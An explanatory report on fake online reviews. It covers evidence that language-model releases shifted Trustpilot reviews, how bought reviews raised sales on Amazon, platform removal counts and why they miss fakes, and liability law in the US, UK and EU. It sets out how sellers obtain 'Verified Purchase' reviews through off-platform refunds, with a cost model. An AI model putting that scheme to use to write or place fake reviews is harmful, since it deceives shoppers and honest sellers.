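Lerman and colleagues studied fake reviews on Trustpilot without using text detectors. They reasoned that if people use language models to write fake reviews, a better or cheaper model should change what appears on a review site within days. Using 13.8 million reviews of 136,750 companies from 2023 and 2024, they compared the seven days before each of ten dates with the seven days after. On each date, OpenAI had cut prices, released a model or done both.

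Trustpilot marks a review as verified if it can link it to a confirmed transaction or experience, and about 60 per cent of the reviews had this mark. Lerman and colleagues assumed that fakes would be concentrated among the rest. Their estimate is the change in unverified reviews minus the change in verified ones:

$$(\bar y_{\text{unverified, after}} - \bar y_{\text{unverified, before}}) - (\bar y_{\text{verified, after}} - \bar y_{\text{verified, before}})$$

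This subtraction removes anything that affects both groups equally, such as a holiday or a widespread delivery problem.

| Outcome | Change in unverified reviews relative to verified ones |
|---|---|
| Average rating | −0.017 stars |
| Share of one-star reviews | +0.34 percentage points |
| Share of five-star reviews | −0.46 percentage points |

The shift was largest three to five days after the event. It came mainly from the four dates when OpenAI released a model without cutting prices. The changes were clearest for companies with the fewest and the most reviews. Lerman and colleagues suggest that firms are using language models to attack competitors more than to praise themselves, perhaps because a platform can more easily tell who benefits from fake praise.

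That would matter for the laboratory evidence, because most recent attack studies test only promotion. But the support for it is weak. An increase of 0.34 percentage points is about one extra one-star review for every 290 unverified reviews. The study found a reliable rise only in the share of one-star reviews, not in their number. Review length did not change, and neither did the similarity between reviews, which Lerman and colleagues had expected machine-written text to increase.

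Four dates is also a very small sample. An unrelated event in one of those weeks, or a change in Trustpilot's filter, could have affected only the unverified reviews. Lerman and colleagues think a filter change is unlikely to explain such brief and uneven effects, but they can't rule it out. They also can't tell who wrote the reviews. Their method detects only a short-term response to new models, so it can't estimate what share of reviews are machine-written.

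### What bought reviews did to sales on Amazon

The evidence on sales is much stronger because the researchers knew which products had bought reviews. For *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2021), research assistants joined private Facebook groups where Amazon sellers recruited reviewers. On an average day there were about 23 such groups, with some 16,000 members each. The assistants identified roughly 1,500 products between October 2019 and June 2020, and the team tracked each product's reviews, price, sales rank and position in Amazon's search results.

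Few of these products were new or badly rated. The median product had 45 reviews and an average of 4.5 stars when the team first saw its seller recruiting reviewers. In the first two weeks of a campaign, average weekly ratings rose by 0.11 stars and products moved up in search results. Their position numbers fell by about 34 per cent, equivalent to moving from 30th place to 20th. Estimated sales rose from about 16 units a week to 20.

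Those figures don't isolate the effect of the reviews, since many sellers cut prices and bought advertising at the same time. The recruited reviewers also searched for the product and bought it, which may have improved its position. To separate the causes, He and colleagues used a mass deletion of reviews by Amazon in March 2020. Sellers of 74 products had started recruiting just before or during the deletion, and those products gained almost no reviews. The researchers used these products as the control group and the other 1,307 as the treated group, matching the two on age, ratings and number of reviews.

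Compared with the unlucky products, the others had about 10 per cent more reviews in total and a sales rank about 31 per cent lower (a lower number means higher sales). A product ranked 26,000th would have moved to about 18,000th. The paper prints 45.5 per cent, but its coefficient of −0.375 is on a logarithmic scale and converts to 31 per cent. When the researchers falsely dated the deletion four weeks earlier or later as a check, the difference disappeared, as it should have. If recruited customers still bought the unlucky products, the comparison also removes most of the effect of their purchases.

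The gain in sales faded after recruitment stopped, but the better search position lasted for at least two months. Dissatisfied buyers left more one-star reviews, which made up over 20 per cent of new ratings for the newest products.

This supports the laboratory finding that a modest number of fake reviews can affect an item's visibility. It doesn't confirm the laboratory effect sizes, which range from almost no users affected to more than half. In several of those tests, fake reviews made up most of the target's reviews, whereas an increase of about 10 per cent was enough to change sales on Amazon. Sales rank also reflects the choices of shoppers who read the reviews and saw the higher average, which offline tests don't measure. He and colleagues didn't vary the wording, so their study can't show whether the text had any effect beyond that of the five stars.

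### Have machine-written reviews shifted a live recommender?

The closest public cases don't include measurements from before and after the fake reviews appeared. Fortune (2024) reported that DoubleVerify, an advertising-measurement company, had found tens of thousands of AI-generated reviews supporting thousands of malicious apps in the major app stores. The report doesn't show how much the reviews changed any app's ranking. In ABC News' *The internet is rife with fake reviews. Will AI make it worse?*, Spero said that some AI-generated reviews on Amazon had risen to the top of review listings. This affects which reviews a shopper sees first, but it doesn't show whether the reviews changed which products Amazon recommends.

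Fake reviews that businesses aimed at live chatbots prompted Luo and Chen's study, but Luo and Chen used saved web pages to measure the effect.

To prove that machine-written reviews had changed a live platform's recommendations, an outsider would need to know which reviews a machine wrote, whether the recommender used them, and what it would have shown without them. Text detectors make too many mistakes to establish whether a machine wrote any single review. Platforms keep their designs private, and recommendations differ between users and change from day to day. Even if a product is suddenly recommended more often after a burst of machine-written praise, the increase could come from a price cut or from the reviews' star ratings rather than their text.

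A platform could find out far more easily than outside researchers whether fake reviews changed its recommendations. Whenever it removes a large group of fake reviews, it can retrain a copy of the recommender without them and run the same comparisons as a laboratory test, including those that separate the effect of the review text from that of the star ratings. But the companies best placed to detect a case of poisoning have little reason to publish it, so we can infer little from the lack of public cases about how often poisoning happens.

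### What the platforms report

The large platforms all check reviews automatically and publish counts of what they stop. Amazon says its software checks each review for known signs of fakery before publication and that the vast majority are posted right away. According to Digital Commerce 360 (2026), the company blocked or removed more than 275 million fake reviews in 2024. *New ways we're protecting businesses on Maps* (Samantaray, 2026) gives Google's count for 2025. When reviews of a business suddenly surge, Google can remove the spam, pause new reviews and show customers a notice.

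Yelp says that its software scores each review on hundreds of signals about quality, reliability and user activity, and that its staff infiltrate groups that trade reviews. In 2025 it placed 363 warnings on business pages after finding suspicious praise from one internet address or from connected accounts. Tripadvisor (2025) says that businesses promoting themselves accounted for 54 per cent of the fraud it found in 2024. Hospitality Today's *Trust in travel* reports that 87.8 per cent of reviews passed Tripadvisor's automated checks, 7.3 per cent failed them and 4.9 per cent went to moderators. At Trustpilot, software made 90 per cent of the removals in 2024.

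| Platform | Reviews received or published | Removed or blocked | Suspected machine-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, 2024 | – | Over 275 million | – |
| Google Maps, 2025 | Over 1 billion published | Over 292 million | – |
| Yelp, 2025 | About 22 million received | 11% removed by staff | Nearly 500,000 |
| Tripadvisor, 2024 | About 31 million received | 2.7 million | 214,000 |
| Trustpilot, 2025 | – | 7.8 million | – |

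(Tripadvisor's total is a calculation from the number and share of reviews that it moderated.)

These counts don't measure the same thing. Google's includes every review that broke its policies, whether or not it was fake. Yelp leaves another 17 per cent of reviews on the site but doesn't recommend them. The share that Yelp's staff removed rose from 3 per cent in 2024, according to Yelp's previous report, to 11 per cent in 2025. Much of that increase probably came from the closure in 2025 of about 890,000 accounts that advertised fake airline phone lines, rather than from a surge in fake reviews. When Yelp closes an account for deception, it also removes the account's reviews.

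Platforms also have different rules on AI writing tools. Yelp forbids reviewers to use them, even to describe a real experience. Tripadvisor removes AI-written reviews even when it doesn't think they are fake, because, as Foley told CNBC, it doesn't want "a sea of sameness". Amazon and Trustpilot told the Associated Press in 2024 that they accept AI-assisted reviews that reflect a genuine experience. Because Yelp's ban also covers honest reviews, we can't assume that all of its half a million suspected AI reviews are fraudulent.

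### Why removals don't show what was missed

A platform that removes more fake reviews may have a better filter, or it may receive more fakes. If it removes eight of every 100 reviews and all eight are fake, that rate still doesn't show how many of the remaining 92 are fake.

| Share of fakes caught | Fakes submitted per 100 reviews | Fakes left | Share of published reviews that are fake |
|---|---|---|---|
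| 90% | 8.9 | 0.9 | 1% |
| 50% | 16 | 8 | 9% |
| 20% | 40 | 32 | 35% |

All three platforms would publish the same removal count. Honest reviews deleted by mistake also raise the count, which adds to the uncertainty.

To estimate what share of fake reviews a filter catches, someone has to know which reviews are fake without relying on the filter. The British consumer organisation Which? went undercover and paid brokers for reviews. Google let it add a fake business, and the bought reviews appeared there. Bought reviews also appeared on Trustpilot, though more slowly. These purchases show that the filters can fail, but there were too few to estimate how often.

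The study by He and colleagues covered a much larger group of products known to have bought fake reviews. Amazon eventually deleted about 43 per cent of those products' reviews, but the deleted reviews had been online for a mean of more than 100 days and a median of 53. Half of the campaigns to recruit reviewers lasted six days or less. A review counted in an annual removal total may therefore have been deleted after the seller had made the extra sales and a recommender had trained on it.

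A random audit would give a better estimate. If investigators examined 1,000 published reviews with full access to account and purchase records and found 20 fakes, they would estimate that about 2 per cent of published reviews are fake, with a range of roughly 1.2 to 3.1 per cent. None of the removal totals above includes such an estimate.

### Purchase checks and refunded purchases

Requiring reviewers to buy the product makes each fake review more expensive. This requirement is probably the most direct obstacle to the laboratory attacks, which create accounts and ratings for free. But a seller can still meet it by refunding the buyer.

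In the groups that He and colleagues studied, the seller asked the reviewer to find the product through a keyword search, buy it at the normal price and usually wait about ten days before posting. After the five-star review appeared, the seller refunded the money through PayPal. For about 15 per cent of products, the seller also paid the reviewer an extra $6.24 on average. Amazon saw a full-price order from a real customer with an established account, and gave the review its "Verified Purchase" badge.

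The seller gets most of the price back through Amazon, so the refund costs less than it seems. If *p* is the price, *m* the cost of making the product, *b* any extra payment, and τ, *g* and *c* the rates for sales tax, PayPal's fee and Amazon's commission, one review costs

$$C = m + p(\tau + g + c) + b$$

An ordinary sale earns the seller *p*(1 − *c*) − *m*. The table applies He and colleagues' rates of 6.56, 2.9 and 8 per cent to a $25 product and assumes no extra payment.

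| Cost of making the product | Cost of one review | Extra sales needed to recover it |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | $24.37 | 8.1 |
| $15 | $19.37 | 2.4 |
| $5 | $9.37 | 0.5 |

The check therefore deters sellers least when their goods cost little to make, and these sellers may have the most to hide. At $19.37 each, the 43 fake reviews in a typical laboratory attack would cost about $830.

Invented accounts would cost more if the recommender counted only verified purchases. Each laboratory profile also rates about six filler items, and buying six $25 products with tax adds about $160 per account, or nearly $6,900 for 43 accounts. Recruiting real customers avoids this cost because they already have a purchase history. Because that history is genuine, these customers are also harder to catch with detectors that look for implausible combinations of products.

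A language model barely reduces the price of a refunded review, since most of the money goes on the product and fees. It could save the reviewer some effort and make the reviews longer and more varied. It saves an attacker much more where reviews can be posted without a purchase.

Purchase checks also make attacks on rivals expensive. The attacker has to pay the rival's full price, gets none of it back, and shares the benefit with the rival's other competitors. This is a reason He and colleagues give for expecting few fake negative reviews on Amazon. An unverified one-star review on Trustpilot requires no purchase, which fits Lerman and colleagues' suggestion that fakes there are mostly negative.

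Amazon's "verified purchase" badge is weak evidence that a review is honest. Among products whose sellers bought reviews, 98 per cent of the reviews Amazon deleted were verified purchases, compared with 96 per cent of those it kept. Spero found the badge on 93 per cent of the reviews that Pangram flagged as AI-generated, though many of those reviewers may have been genuine customers. Amazon says its AI-generated review summaries draw only on verified purchases. This keeps out reviews from accounts that bought nothing, but a refunded customer's review can still end up in a summary.

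The refund happens outside the shop, so the shop's records don't show it. A platform can look for groups of accounts that keep buying the same obscure products, or for attempts to recruit reviewers. In 2025, Yelp sent more than 1,020 reports about attempts to trade reviews to sites such as Facebook and Reddit, and 60 per cent of them led to action.

### Who is liable

Under US, UK and EU law, a review's legality depends on whether it reflects a real experience, so using a language model does not make an honest review unlawful. Spero's article calls AI-generated reviews illegal under US federal law, but this is true only of fake ones.

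| | Who can be penalised for a fake review | What a platform must do | Does machine authorship matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | Those who write, sell or knowingly buy it | No duty under the rule if it merely hosts reviews | No |
| UK | Traders who submit or commission it | Take reasonable steps to prevent and remove fakes | No |
| EU | Traders who submit or commission it | Explain whether and how it checks reviewers | Not under consumer law |

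In the US, the Federal Trade Commission's 2024 rule allows courts to impose civil penalties of more than $50,000 per knowing violation. But US law doesn't generally hold platforms responsible for what outsiders post, according to ABC News. In December 2025 the agency sent warning letters to ten companies about possible violations of the rule.

The FTC has been less consistent about the makers of writing tools. In September 2024, before the rule took effect, it sued the company behind Rytr, an AI writing assistant, under its general powers against unfair and deceptive practices. It said some subscribers had produced hundreds, and perhaps thousands, of reviews for businesses including garage-door repairers and sellers of "replica" handbags. The company accepted an order to stop offering the review tool, but the FTC set the order aside in December 2025, citing the Trump administration's AI policy.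 A business that posts a fake review is still liable, whichever tool it used.

The UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 goes further. Since April 2025 it has banned submitting or commissioning fake reviews and required those who publish reviews to take reasonable and proportionate steps against them. The Competition and Markets Authority can fine a company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover without going to court. Pangram's chief executive complained in TechRadar that neither the Act nor the regulator's draft guidance mentioned AI. The omission leaves a smaller gap than he suggests, because the Act covers reviews that do not reflect a genuine experience, including those invented by a machine.

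EU consumer law has banned submitting or commissioning false reviews since May 2022, under Directive 2019/2161. A trader that shows reviews must tell consumers whether and how it makes sure that they come from real customers. It may claim that reviews come from real customers only if it has taken reasonable steps to check. National authorities enforce these rules, and in March 2026 Italy's competition authority fined Trustpilot about $4.6 million for misleading customers about how its service worked and failing to verify that reviews were authentic. The EU's AI Act separately includes a duty for developers to mark generated text in a form that software can recognise. Such a mark would help to identify machine-written reviews, though not all of these are fake.

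The platform duties matter because sellers can be hard to reach. He and colleagues found US trademark records for the sellers of about 70 per cent of their products, and 84 per cent of those products came from sellers in mainland China. A US or European regulator would struggle to collect a fine from a small company there, but it can fine a marketplace operating in its own country if the law requires the marketplace to act.
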